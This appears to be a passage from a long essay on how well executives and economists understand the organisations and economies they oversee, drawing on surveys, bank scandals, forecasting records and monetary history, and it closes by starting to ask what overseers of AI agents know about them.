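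For *No One Knows Your Strategy* (2018), Donald Sull, Charles Sull and James Yoder asked people in 124 organisations to list their company's main priorities, which the top team had chosen. Only 28% of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out the strategy could name three. At one technology firm, 97% of managers said they understood the priorities clearly, but only about a quarter could list three of the five. Only about half of top team members gave matching lists, and agreement was much lower one level below.

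The gap between 97% and a quarter resembles the illusion of explanatory depth that Rozenblit and Keil found for zips and locks, although executives may still act on a priority they can't recite. This gap also affects what the chief executive can know about her managers. She may reasonably suppose that they are pursuing the five priorities, since nearly all of them would tell her so.

### Forecasts of the market and of the firm

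The largest body of evidence about executives' forecasts concerns the stock market, which they don't control. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, researchers at Duke University asked senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, what the S&P 500 index of American shares would return over the next year. Each executive also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If the executives judged their uncertainty correctly, the return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, found that it fell between them for only 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts.

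The executives' average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns from 1950 to 2011 spanned 42.2 points. If returns follow a bell curve of that width, even a perfectly centred 14.5-point range would contain only about 34% of them, which is close to what happened. So the executives' main error was making their ranges far too narrow. They widened them when markets were turbulent, but by too little, and only 23% of returns fell inside in the more turbulent half of the quarters.

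*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) used 14,800 forecasts made over twelve years to track executives who answered repeatedly. The forecasts were right on average, but the executives' ranges were too narrow. They learned slowly from yearly feedback, widening their ranges after a miss but still not enough.

Finance chiefs who forecast the stock market badly may still know their firms well. Almost nobody can predict the market a year ahead, and an executive who is hopeless at it may still forecast next quarter's orders very well. In a 2007 survey, Ben-David and colleagues also asked executives what return their own firms would make on that year's investments, again with a low and a high figure, and got 331 usable answers. The ranges implied a typical deviation of 5.3 percentage points. The return on capital at American public companies had varied by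 36.5 points in the preceding years, so the ranges look much too narrow. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects.

But Ben-David and colleagues could not see how the projects turned out, so they could not count misses as they had for the market. The comparison with other companies' returns is also rough, because a firm's investments for the year may include dozens of projects whose good and bad luck partly cancel out, and their lifetime return should vary less than one year's profit. The executives were probably overconfident about their own firms too, but this survey can't show by how much.

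Executives appear better informed in surveys designed to measure firms' own forecasts. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) describes a regular survey of about 1,750 American firms of all sizes. Executives' growth expectations strongly predicted their firms' later growth. Those who said they were less certain made larger errors, so executives also knew something about the limits of their knowledge. Using the same survey, Barrero later found that managers were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average, but underestimated how much their sales could vary and expected recent trends to continue for too long.

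"Highly predictive" is a weaker standard than the one used for the retail chain, where a forecaster had to beat a mechanical rule. If growth is steady from year to year, anybody's forecast would look good. Still, a stranger could not have told Barrero and colleagues which of 1,750 firms would grow. Executives generally seem able to say roughly where their own firm is going over the coming year, but much less able to say how badly wrong they might be. An overseer needs the second ability at least as much, because the losses that end careers tend to fall outside the forecast range.

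### Whether chief executives make a difference

Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tested whether top executives matter by following those who moved from one large American firm to another. If an executive has a style of her own, the second firm should come to resemble the first in ways that neither firm's history explains. *Managing with Style* (2003) reported this resemblance in policies such as how much a firm borrows and how readily it buys other companies, and also in profits. A firm's identity and circumstances accounted for about 72% of the variation in its return on assets, and adding the identity of its executives raised this to about 77%.

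Firms choose their executives, however. A board that has decided to cut costs hires somebody known for cutting costs, and the executive then gets the credit for the board's decision. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) examined departures that firms had not chosen, such as deaths. Firms' policies changed no more than usual after those departures, but they did change after departures that the board had brought about, which suggests that at least some of an executive's "style" comes from the board.

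In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon used Danish records to match the heads of thousands of small and medium-sized firms with their hospital stays. Illness removes an executive for a while without any decision by the board. Profits and investment fell while the chief executive was away, and the effect was larger in growing firms and in those that depended on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no comparable effect.

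Chief executives affect their firms, at least in Denmark, but this is weak evidence of whether they understand them. If every contract needs the chief executive's signature, the firm will lose money when she spends a month in hospital, even if she normally signs without reading. The players in the sugar factory also affected output, and few could explain how. Neither study recorded what the executives intended, so neither tests their ability to intervene. In Bertrand and Schoar's figures, an executive who reliably ruins firms has just as strong an effect as one who improves them.

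In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) paid consultants to advise a random selection of textile plants in India. The consultants introduced simple practices, such as recording defects and keeping an inventory of yarn. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with plants that received much less advice. The owners had run these plants for years and stood to gain from the extra profit, but many had never heard of the practices or didn't believe they would be profitable. They had full authority over their plants and ran them well enough to stay in business, yet could not have said which changes would improve them most.

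In larger firms, executives also have to wait a long time to learn whether a change worked. Bandiera and colleagues found that a new chief executive takes three years to make a difference to a firm's performance, far longer than the four-week delay that the beer game's players could not handle. Over three years, a firm's markets, products and staff all change, so an executive who sees profits rise can hardly tell how much of the rise she caused.

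### JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012

An official inquiry can read a firm's messages and show how these kinds of knowledge fit together inside it, which surveys and averages rarely do. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts that gain or lose value as companies seem more or less likely to repay their debts. A small group of traders in London ran the portfolio for an office whose main job was to invest the bank's spare deposits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) traces what the traders and their superiors knew.

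Management's attempt to intervene was the first thing to go wrong. Late in 2011, the bank's management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to decide how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling assets, but the traders instead bought new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones. In three months, the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion, and it became so large that the traders could not get out of it without moving prices against themselves.

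Senior managers had plenty of aggregate figures. The portfolio breached the bank's risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, or about four times every trading day. In January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, personally approved a temporary increase in one bank-wide limit. At the end of that month, the office adopted a new formula for the measure behind that limit, which halved its reported risk overnight while the traders kept buying. Another measure pointed to a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, which turned out to be close to the actual loss, but a risk officer dismissed it as garbage. By March the traders were also overvaluing their positions, which hid hundreds of millions of dollars in losses from everyone above them.

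The traders knew about all the particular decisions. One told his supervisor at the end of January that the size of the positions was becoming scary. The head of the office ordered the traders to stop in late March, after most of the damage was done. According to the newspaper Dawn's summary of the subcommittee's findings, senior managers had heard about the bad bets for months and had done little. Dimon's own prediction was poor. On 13 April he told analysts that the matter was "a complete tempest in a teapot", and four weeks later the bank announced a loss of $2 billion.

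The story became public because traders at other firms noticed that somebody in London was making enormous bets and told reporters. The bank's regulator, which had received incomplete reports from the office, learned much of it from the newspapers. Once the bank's leaders started asking in earnest, they found answers in recorded calls and old emails. The bank had had most of the information they needed since January. They had asked too few questions, and when they did get a number that should have alarmed them, someone gave them a reason to think it was wrong.

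### Wells Fargo's sales practices

JPMorgan's trouble involved a handful of specialists. At Wells Fargo, which did most of its business through local branches, thousands of ordinary employees tried to meet sales goals by opening accounts that customers had never requested. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million over as many as 2.1 million such accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. A committee of four directors then ordered an investigation, in which lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents their findings.

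The bank's investigators had known of particular cases since at least 2002, when they found that most of the staff at a Colorado branch had been issuing debit cards without customers' consent. By 2004 they were warning that such cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. Branch staff knew how they were meeting their targets, and regional managers knew the targets were unrealistic. Some managers called them the "50/50 plan" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them.

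John Stumpf, the chief executive, knew that the retail bank dismissed about 1% of its employees every year for breaking sales rules, and he took this as evidence that nearly everyone was honest. The retail bank had around 100,000 employees, so 1% a year comes to about 5,000 people in five years. According to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, the bank's directors maintain that they first learned of the total, 5,300 dismissals, when regulators announced the penalty. The total sounds more alarming than the annual rate, and asking how many rule-breakers the bank had not caught would have made either figure more alarming.

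Executives at Wells Fargo also relied on a figure inflated by fraud. Every quarter, the bank told investors how many products the average household held with it, and its chief executive, John Stumpf, wanted the number to reach eight. The count included accounts that nobody had asked for. Because the fraud rose along with the targets, an executive could have forecast the number very accurately every quarter and still been wrong about what it measured.

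Wells Fargo's sales goals were an intervention that had its intended effect and also a ruinous unintended one. For years the bank dismissed the people it caught and trained the rest, but it kept the cause, the sales goals in its branches, until after the 2016 settlement. The inquiry blamed much of this on Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank. According to its report, she "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information", and she kept the number of dismissals from the board (Canadian HR Reporter, *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*). Stumpf was "too slow to investigate or critically challenge" the practices (quoted in 6abc, *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation*, 2017).

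The public learned of the pressure on branch staff from the *Los Angeles Times* in 2013. The city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. The bank settled with regulators a year later, when the practice was at least fourteen years old.

This account comes partly from directors who had an interest in concluding that a subordinate hid the facts from them. The committee included the board's chair and vice-chair, and shareholders were about to vote on whether to keep them. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a commentary published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls such inquiries nominally independent but in-house. But the dates of the early warnings come from the bank's own files, and the directors look bad for learning the total three years after a newspaper reported the story.

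### The directed telescope

Armies have had this problem for longer than banks, and the military historian Martin van Creveld describes a remedy in *Command in War* (1985). Reports become shorter and more standardised at each level of the chain of command, until they contain little that the commander could use. He therefore also needs what van Creveld calls a "directed telescope", a means of looking past the chain at any part of the army he chooses. Napoleon sent trusted officers to inspect a road, a fortress or one of his own corps and report to him alone. In the Second World War, the British general Bernard Montgomery had a team of young liaison officers who drove to the fighting units each day and told him in the evening what they had seen.

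The telescope, a close look at one part of the organization, supplements the ordinary reports. Ideally the commander uses the reports to find where something looks odd, and the telescope to find out what it is. At JPMorgan, the reports already showed four breaches of risk limits a day, all connected to one office. Dimon needed someone with no stake in that office to sit beside the traders for a week. Checking randomly chosen trades from across the bank would have been nearly useless, because the danger lay in a single portfolio.

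Random checks of customers would have exposed the false accounts at Wells Fargo years earlier. The bank's consultants identified 2.1 million suspect accounts out of about 93 million, or roughly one in 45. If a director had phoned 200 randomly chosen customers with new accounts and asked whether they had wanted them, the chance of reaching at least one who had not would have been about 99%, and the average number would have been four or five. Some of the suspect accounts were probably genuine, and some customers forget what they have signed, but a few days of calls would still have revealed the problem. Reading 200 of the bank's records would not have. A false account looks much like a real one on file, so the director had to ask someone outside the reporting chain who knew the truth and had no reason to hide it.

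Executives already have some weak ways to learn about their firms outside normal reporting channels. Those Mintzberg studied liked gossip, and those Porter and Nohria studied spent a few hours a week with ordinary employees. But staff tidy up before the chief executive visits, and a branch manager will not admit to fraud in casual conversation. Stronger methods create other problems. Officers in the field resented Napoleon's emissaries, and subordinates who feel spied on may tell their superiors even less through normal channels. Observers who report to one powerful person can also learn what that person likes to hear. And leaders see only the places they choose to examine, so a leader who suspects nothing will mostly look in the wrong ones.

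### How skewed the evidence is

Inquiries cover firms that failed, so they don't show how well informed the leaders of successful firms were. Suppose eight in ten failed firms had badly informed leaders. That would link poor information to failure if the figure were two in ten among successful firms, but not if it were also eight in ten. Mezias and Starbuck's results suggest that misinformed managers are common in firms that have not failed, so the difference between failed and successful firms may be smaller than the two banks make it seem.

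Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. They know which e-mail mattered, whereas the executive received it among hundreds of others, many of which also contained warnings. It is easy to see now that the $6.3 billion estimate deserved attention, but nobody has counted how many equally alarming estimates at other banks came to nothing.

These studies are biased in different directions. Only 5% to 8% of the finance executives whom Duke invited replied in a typical quarter, although Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to answer. Larger firms were overrepresented, and their executives were slightly better calibrated, so calibration across all firms may be a little worse than the survey found. Porter and Nohria's 27 subjects had all attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, according to MGMA, and agreed to let an assistant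 log how they spent their time for three months, so they probably thought about their use of time more than most chief executives do. Quizzes tend to make managers look more ignorant than they are, because a manager who can't recall a sales figure may know whom to ask for it.

Even with generous allowances for all this, executives understand their firms much better in some of the four senses than in others. They know the particular decisions that people bring to them, which are a small and biased selection. They have many aggregate figures in mind, but some are badly wrong, and they often lack the comparisons they need to interpret them. They do best at predicting their own firm's growth a year ahead. They can change their firms, but no study has shown that they reliably get the changes they intend.

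Precedent therefore shows that firms can prosper under leaders who don't understand them in detail. At both banks, though, people lower down understood what was happening long before the leaders did, and rival traders, reporters and a city's lawyers made it public. Firms have always relied on such people, so the survival of firms doesn't show what their leaders could have managed without them.

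## What the record of economists shows about how well they know economies

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that whole economies depend on people like the traders and branch staff who knew what was wrong at the two banks. He argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no single mind holds all the knowledge an economy runs on. One person knows about a half-empty cargo ship, another about an idle machine or a colleague whose skill is going to waste. Much of this knowledge soon goes out of date. It is also lost in statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality. A planner who worked from statistics would therefore have to leave many decisions to the person he called the "man on the spot".

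A person knows his own corner of the economy but little about the rest. Hayek thought prices made up for this. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises and tens of thousands of people use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it rose.

In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), Hayek concluded that a science of anything with so many parts can predict patterns but not particular events. A biologist can't use the theory of evolution to predict which species will appear next, but the theory does rule some things out, such as a horse born with wings. Similarly, an economist can predict that capping rents far below the market level will cause a shortage of flats, but not which family will fail to find one. In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, Scheall uses the name Hayek's "data problem" for the hopelessness of gathering enough facts for precise predictions, and argues that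 Hayek's method implies a separate problem with the theories themselves.

### Whether a computer could do the planner's work

In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It would start with any prices, then raise those of goods in short supply and lower those of goods in surplus until supply matched demand. Huerta de Soto (2014), in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution*, describes such schemes as attempts to create a "quasi-market". In an essay published posthumously in 1967, Lange gave a much simpler answer to Hayek's objection that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations involved. He wrote that a computer would solve them in less than a second, and asked, "So what's the trouble?" He regarded the market as an old computing device that works slowly, swings back and forth and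 may never reach the answer.

Computers have become vastly faster since then, but speed helps only with solving the equations, and somebody still has to supply the numbers. According to Hayward, in *Hayek's Central Thesis at 80*, Hayek's insight was that the necessary information doesn't exist and never can, however much data and computing power planners have. In 1900, for example, no survey could have found out what families would pay for a television, because they had never seen one and didn't know themselves. Lange pointed out that the television industry created the demand for sets, and concluded that planners should base long-term investment on calculated future prices instead of present ones. But to calculate those prices, planners would need to know what people will pay for things that nobody has offered them yet.

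The rejoinder is weaker for facts that exist but nobody has written down. An AI agent that notices a half-empty lorry can log it, and an assistant can search millions of such entries, which no planner could do in 1945. The owner of the retail chain may therefore be able to collect much of what her agents notice, but not what her customers and farmers have yet to decide. A farmer may not know whether a lower lettuce price would make him sell his land until she offers him that price.

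### Forecasts of recessions

Economists who predict what markets will do leave a record that others can check. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected forecasts of economic growth for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, using the average forecast of a panel of private-sector economists for each country. They counted any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, and found 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years.

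An obvious baseline is to predict every year that there will be no recession, which is wrong 153 times. The forecasters' skill is then 1 − (their wrong calls ÷ 153), much as it was calculated for the retailer's weekly forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms | Skill | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | −0.02 | 5.85 points |
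| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | −0.03 | 4.82 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 0.37 | 2.01 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.56 | 0.41 points |

In April of the year before, the forecasters were right in 1,150 country-years and the rule in 1,153. In April of the recession year, they still expected growth in 69 of the 153 cases.

This measure of skill treats a missed recession and a false alarm as equally bad, though few finance ministers would weigh them equally. The early forecasts predicted five recessions that the rule missed and raised eight false alarms, so they were useful to anyone who considers a missed recession at least 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The early warnings were rare but informative, since five of the thirteen (38%) were correct, whereas only 12% of all country-years were recessions.

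Forecasters had often noticed that something was wrong. By October of the year before a recession, they had lowered their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, though seldom to below zero. An and colleagues could not settle whether forecasters lacked information or had too little to gain from predicting a recession, but they lean towards a lack of information because forecasters also underestimated booms. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts of that year's growth were about 1.5 percentage points too low. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has its own economists and access to governments, did about as badly as private-sector forecasters.

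Other counts are similar. According to a column on VoxEU, forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008–09 as the previous year was ending. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that the IMF had projected 111 slumps by the spring of the year they occurred, fewer than a quarter of the total. This is worse than the 81 out of 153 that An and colleagues found for the IMF at the same stage, and BNN Bloomberg's count evidently includes countries as small as Nauru. American economists have a better record in Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, with eight calls that matched real recessions and only two false alarms, in 1988 and 2022, though most of the correct calls came after the recession had begun.

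### Forecasts of inflation since 2014

Central banks set interest rates to keep inflation near a target, which in Britain is 2%, and they publish forecasts to explain their decisions. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) compared the Bank of England's inflation forecasts with two mechanical rules. One forecasts no change in inflation. The other, an autoregressive model, calculates future inflation from a few past inflation rates.

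From 2014 to 2018, the Bank's forecasts for a year ahead were wrong by 0.87 points on average. The first rule was wrong by 1.32 points and the second by 1.09, so the Bank's skill was 0.34 against the first and 0.20 against the second. From 2019 to 2023, which included the pandemic and the energy crisis, the Bank's average error rose to 2.39 points. The rules' errors also rose, so the Bank's skill fell only to 0.23 and 0.15. At three years ahead, its skill against the autoregressive model fell from 0.35 to −0.04. Each period contains only 20 quarters, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

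The Bank's three-year forecasts are also partly statements of intent. Coroneo notes that they stay close to 2%, and the Bank can help make such a forecast come true by changing interest rates. She also cites research finding that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has an advantage over market forecasters because it knows its own plans. Somebody who controls part of a system can therefore forecast it better without knowing more about how it works. If the owner of the retail chain had already decided to cut prices, she could likewise predict next week's sales better than an outsider.

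British inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecasts, according to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Russia had invaded Ukraine in between, and the Bank's economists estimate that higher energy prices explain about half of the error and other global events most of the rest. That explanation does not cover the following years, when the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were repeatedly too low.

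Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) partly blame the forecast errors on slow reactions. A run of errors in the same direction, each larger than the last, is a sign that a trend has broken, and they show that forecasters who updated their models immediately could have done substantially better over 2021–24. They tested the method on a surge whose course they already knew, so it is not yet known how often it would mistake a passing disturbance for a new trend.

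The former chair of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, reviewed the Bank's record at its invitation. He found that its errors had become much larger since 2020, but so had those of other central banks and outside forecasters. Between spring 2021 and autumn 2023, the typical error of the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts was 4.60 points, and that of a large panel of private forecasters was 4.67. (These are root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses.)

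The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.97, so a second opinion would have helped very little. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts with errors that closely correlated reduces the typical error by less than 1%. An owner who consults two assistants built on the same model could likewise gain little from the second.

Some of the Bank's errors came from assumptions that its own conventions required. In February 2021 its forecasters had to assume that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would end on the announced date. Most people expected ministers to extend it, which they soon did, so unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast. Bernanke also attributes to such assumptions part of the Bank's error in November 2022, when it predicted a mild but long recession that never happened.

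The Bank of England concludes that no alternative it examined would have outperformed its forecasts over 2015–25. The Bank was evaluating its own forecasts, but it published its data and code, and some of the results are unflattering. For unemployment a year ahead, a model that used only past unemployment made errors about a fifth smaller than the Bank's. For inflation two or three years ahead, a model that used only past inflation did as well as the Bank's staff, who had models, surveys and meetings to draw on.

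### The Lucas critique

A forecaster can do well by relying on a pattern that would fail anyone who tried to use it to change the economy. Suppose a country's unemployment follows the rule

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. Surprise inflation lowers unemployment because each firm mistakes a general rise in prices for extra demand for its own goods, and hires more staff.

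In a hypothetical economy, inflation has been 0%, 2% or 4% at random for decades, and people sensibly expect 2%. Statisticians can't observe these expectations, but they see that unemployment is 6% when inflation is 0%, 5% when it is 2%, and 4% when it is 4%. The formula "unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation" fits every year on record. The government wants 3% unemployment, which according to the formula requires 6% inflation.

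| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment according to the formula | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year of the policy | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Later years | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| First year back at 2% | 2% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

The policy works for a year, until people learn to expect 6%. After that, the country has its old level of unemployment and three times its old inflation. Surprising people again would take 10% inflation, and the time after that 14%. If people had believed the government when it announced the plan, unemployment would not have fallen even in the first year.

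Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the numbers in an economist's formula depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so they can change when the government changes its policy. Two years earlier, in his Nobel lecture, Hayek had attacked the theory that governments could guarantee full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He admitted that it was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong statistical evidence behind it, but he considered it false and very harmful to act on. Many economists would call his rejection of the theory too sweeping, since spending does seem to affect employment in the short run.

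Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from things that should change less when policy does, such as how households weigh spending now against spending later. The Bank of England's main model, COMPASS, is one of these models. In the Bank's comparison, COMPASS predicted inflation two years ahead slightly more accurately than the Bank's own forecasts did. A very different model, which used only past inflation, was about as accurate as COMPASS. The version of COMPASS tested included improvements the Bank had made after the energy crisis, so the comparison may overstate its accuracy. Of the two models, only COMPASS can be used to work out what a rise in interest rates would do, but its forecasting record can't show whether its answer is right.

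### Measuring the effect of interest rates

Economists can test such answers more directly by studying what happened after central banks changed interest rates. This is difficult because central banks tend to cut rates when they expect a recession. Low rates therefore often come just before a downturn, and a naive observer might conclude that the cuts caused the downturn.

Christina and David Romer tried two ways around this. In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* (1989), they read the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings and identified six occasions after the Second World War when it set out to lower inflation even if that caused a recession. Nearly three years after such a decision, industrial production was about 12% lower than it would otherwise have been. Critics objected that the inflation or expensive oil that had alarmed the Federal Reserve might have caused some of those recessions anyway.

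In *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks* (2004), the Romers used the confidential forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare before each meeting to calculate how the Fed usually changed interest rates in response to a given forecast. The shock was the difference between the actual change and the usual one. If the Fed usually raised rates by a quarter of a point for a given forecast, but this time raised them by a full point, the shock was three-quarters of a point. The Romers then followed the economy after each shock from 1969 to 1996. A one-point shock reduced industrial production by up to 4.3%, with the largest effect after about two years. Prices hardly moved for almost two years, but were nearly 6% lower after four.

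Other methods gave a fall in production of less than 1%. Olivier Coibion's *Are the Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks Big or Small?* (2012) traces the gap partly to how each method treats the years 1979 to 1982, and concludes that the most likely figure is 2% to 3%. In a later review, Valerie Ramey found that estimates from data since the early 1980s are much less stable, and some have the wrong sign. One likely reason is that central banks have become more predictable, which leaves researchers with few shocks to study. Economists are therefore fairly confident about the direction of the effect, but know its size only roughly.

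The Romers' method works even if the staff's forecasts are inaccurate, as long as they record what policymakers believed at the time. More generally, someone can know what effect a change will have without being able to forecast how the economy will turn out. Suppose output could grow by anything from −2% to 4% next year, and a rise in interest rates would reduce growth by one percentage point whatever else happens. An economist could forecast growth badly and still be exactly right about the effect of the rate rise.

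Forecasts matter again when the policymaker has to decide how much to do. If a rise in rates takes two years to affect prices, a central bank needs some idea of what inflation would be in two years without the rise. A similar delay made Sterman's beer game so hard, and this one is about 25 times as long. When inflation is very high, however, the bank doesn't need a good forecast to know which way to move rates.

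### The disinflation of 1979 to 1982

American consumer prices rose by 11.3% in 1979 and 13.5% in 1980. Paul Volcker became chair of the Federal Reserve in August 1979. That October he announced that the Fed would control the quantity of bank reserves and let interest rates rise or fall as a result. By mid-1981 the overnight lending rate between banks had reached about 19%. Inflation fell to 3.2% in 1983, but unemployment, which had been about 6% when the policy began, peaked at 10.8% at the end of 1982.

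Volcker got the result he intended, and almost any economist could have told him that interest rates of 19% would lower inflation and raise unemployment. Economists were much worse at predicting how much output would be lost. In Arthur Okun's 1978 survey of the leading models, the estimated loss for each point of lower inflation ranged from 6% to 18% of a year's output and averaged 10%. At the average rate, the United States would have lost slightly more than a year's output by bringing inflation down 10.3 points. Some followers of Lucas thought inflation could be lowered almost painlessly if people believed the government was serious about it.

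The actual cost can be estimated from unemployment. If we take 6% as normal, unemployment was too high by 1.1, 1.6, 3.7, 3.6 and 1.5 points in the five years from 1980 to 1984, or 11.5 points in all. By a common rule of thumb, each extra point of unemployment for a year goes with a loss of about 2% of output, which makes the total loss about 23% of a year's output. That is 2.2% for each point by which consumer price inflation fell. Inflation measured by a broader price index fell less, from about 9.5% to 3.6%, which makes the loss 3.9% per point. Both figures are well below Okun's range and well above zero, so both schools were wrong about the size of the cost.

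Volcker succeeded even though he and his colleagues partly misunderstood how their method worked. The Federal Reserve based its policy on the quantity of money because it had long moved in step with total spending. In the early 1980s this relationship broke down, partly because new kinds of bank account changed how people held their money, and in October 1982 the Federal Reserve began giving less weight to its main measure of money.

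Whether Volcker showed an ability to intervene depends on the side effects. He expected unemployment to rise, though not necessarily that far. But high American interest rates also helped push Mexico into announcing in August 1982 that it could not pay its debts, and a crisis followed across Latin America. The high rates also ruined many American savings banks, which had lent for decades at low fixed rates. The outsider who tested the retailer's owner would have marked several of these effects against Volcker. The outsider would also have asked for a comparison group, but there was no second United States where rates stayed low. Oil prices began to fall during those years too, which would have reduced inflation somewhat whatever Volcker did.

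### Totals that are themselves estimates

Economists know economies mainly through totals such as output, prices and employment, but most of these totals are estimates. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers each month how many people they employ. Some answer late, and new firms are missing from the sample until the bureau finds them. On 1 August 2025 the bureau lowered its estimate of the jobs added in May from 144,000 to 19,000, and its estimate for June from 147,000 to 14,000.

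A larger correction followed in September, when the bureau compared its survey with tax records that cover nearly every job. It estimated that the survey had overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000, and the final correction early the next year was only slightly smaller. An error of 911,000 is less than 0.6% of the total of roughly 159 million jobs. But policymakers react mainly to changes in employment, and the error was large compared with the change. The bureau had reported growth of about 1.8 million jobs over the preceding year, and about half of that growth had not occurred.

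British statisticians have had worse trouble with unemployment. Figures from the official labour survey stopped in mid-2023 because too few people were answering it, according to a footnote in Bernanke's review, and he had to use the Bank of England's internal estimate for the following quarter. Revisions also make forecasts harder to judge. The Bank reports that its forecasts of growth and the labour market look better against the first official figures than against later, more complete ones. Forecasts of consumer price inflation don't have this problem, because statisticians don't revise those figures after publication.

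Even an exact total can make an economy look calmer than it is. Hayek noticed that totals are far steadier than the details beneath them. He thought this was because people constantly adjust, as when one supplier steps in the moment another fails to deliver, and not because random changes cancel out. An economist who sees a smooth line on a chart may therefore overlook the effort that keeps it smooth, and get no warning when people can no longer keep it up. Ashby's person in the air-conditioned room was in a similar position.

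If an agent hierarchy logged every decision, its overseer would not face sampling errors or late replies. But she could still measure the wrong thing accurately, as Wells Fargo executives did when they counted accounts that no customer had requested.

### Two readings of the record

If prediction is the test of understanding, this record could be read as showing that economists don't understand economies, because they fail to see recessions coming. The record gives little support to the common defence that governments prevent the recessions economists foresee, so that only the unforeseen ones happen. If governments had prevented many predicted recessions, the forecasts would include many false alarms. An and colleagues counted only eight in 1,153 years without a recession, using forecasts made in April of the year before. The defence could still work if forecasters expect governments to prevent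 a recession and so never predict it. But it can't explain why forecasts made in April of the recession year itself missed nearly half of all recessions, since by then it was too late for a change in interest rates to prevent most of them.

On the other reading, economists have some understanding because they can answer some what-if questions, and the test is whether they can intervene. Bernanke's advice to the Bank is closer to this reading. He recommended that it publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast, showing, for example, what would happen if energy prices jumped or if the Bank chose a different path for interest rates. According to Coroneo, he also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show a range of likely outcomes around the forecast, because he thought their basis was weak. She would keep some estimate of probabilities, because somebody has to choose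 which scenarios to show and the public never sees the risks they leave out. Such probabilities are hard to estimate well, as the finance chiefs showed when their ranges for the stock market were much too narrow.

The second reading has better support, but only for a few questions. Economists can say which way prices and employment will move when interest rates rise, since central banks have raised rates many times. They can say much less about how far prices and employment will move, or about the effects of policies that nobody has tried. In February 2026, the nine members of the Bank of England's policy committee had the same staff, models and data, but according to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), five voted to keep the interest rate at 3.75% and four to cut it to 3.5%.

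Both readings rely on a grasp of aggregate patterns rather than knowledge of particular decisions, which economists mostly leave to the people who make them. Forecasters need totals to start from, and the Romers needed them to measure effects, so an error in the totals weakens both readings. The government in the Lucas example could not have learned from aggregate patterns alone that its formula was about to fail.

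Volcker's success lends some support to the argument from precedent, since he lowered inflation without knowing in detail how the economy worked. But he only had to choose how tight credit should be. Millions of firms and households decided what to make, buy and charge, and most of them knew their own circumstances far better than he did. They also cared how things turned out, and in the winter of 1981–82 American builders mailed pieces of timber to the Federal Reserve to complain that high interest rates had stopped people from buying houses.

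## What people who oversee AI agents know about them today

People who oversee AI agents learn about them mainly by reading the records agents leave of their work or by watching them work. Most of the evidence about these overseers comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that nearly half of the actions agents take through the AI company's public interface are software engineering. Programming is relatively easy to oversee because a programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's legal advice takes a lawyer.

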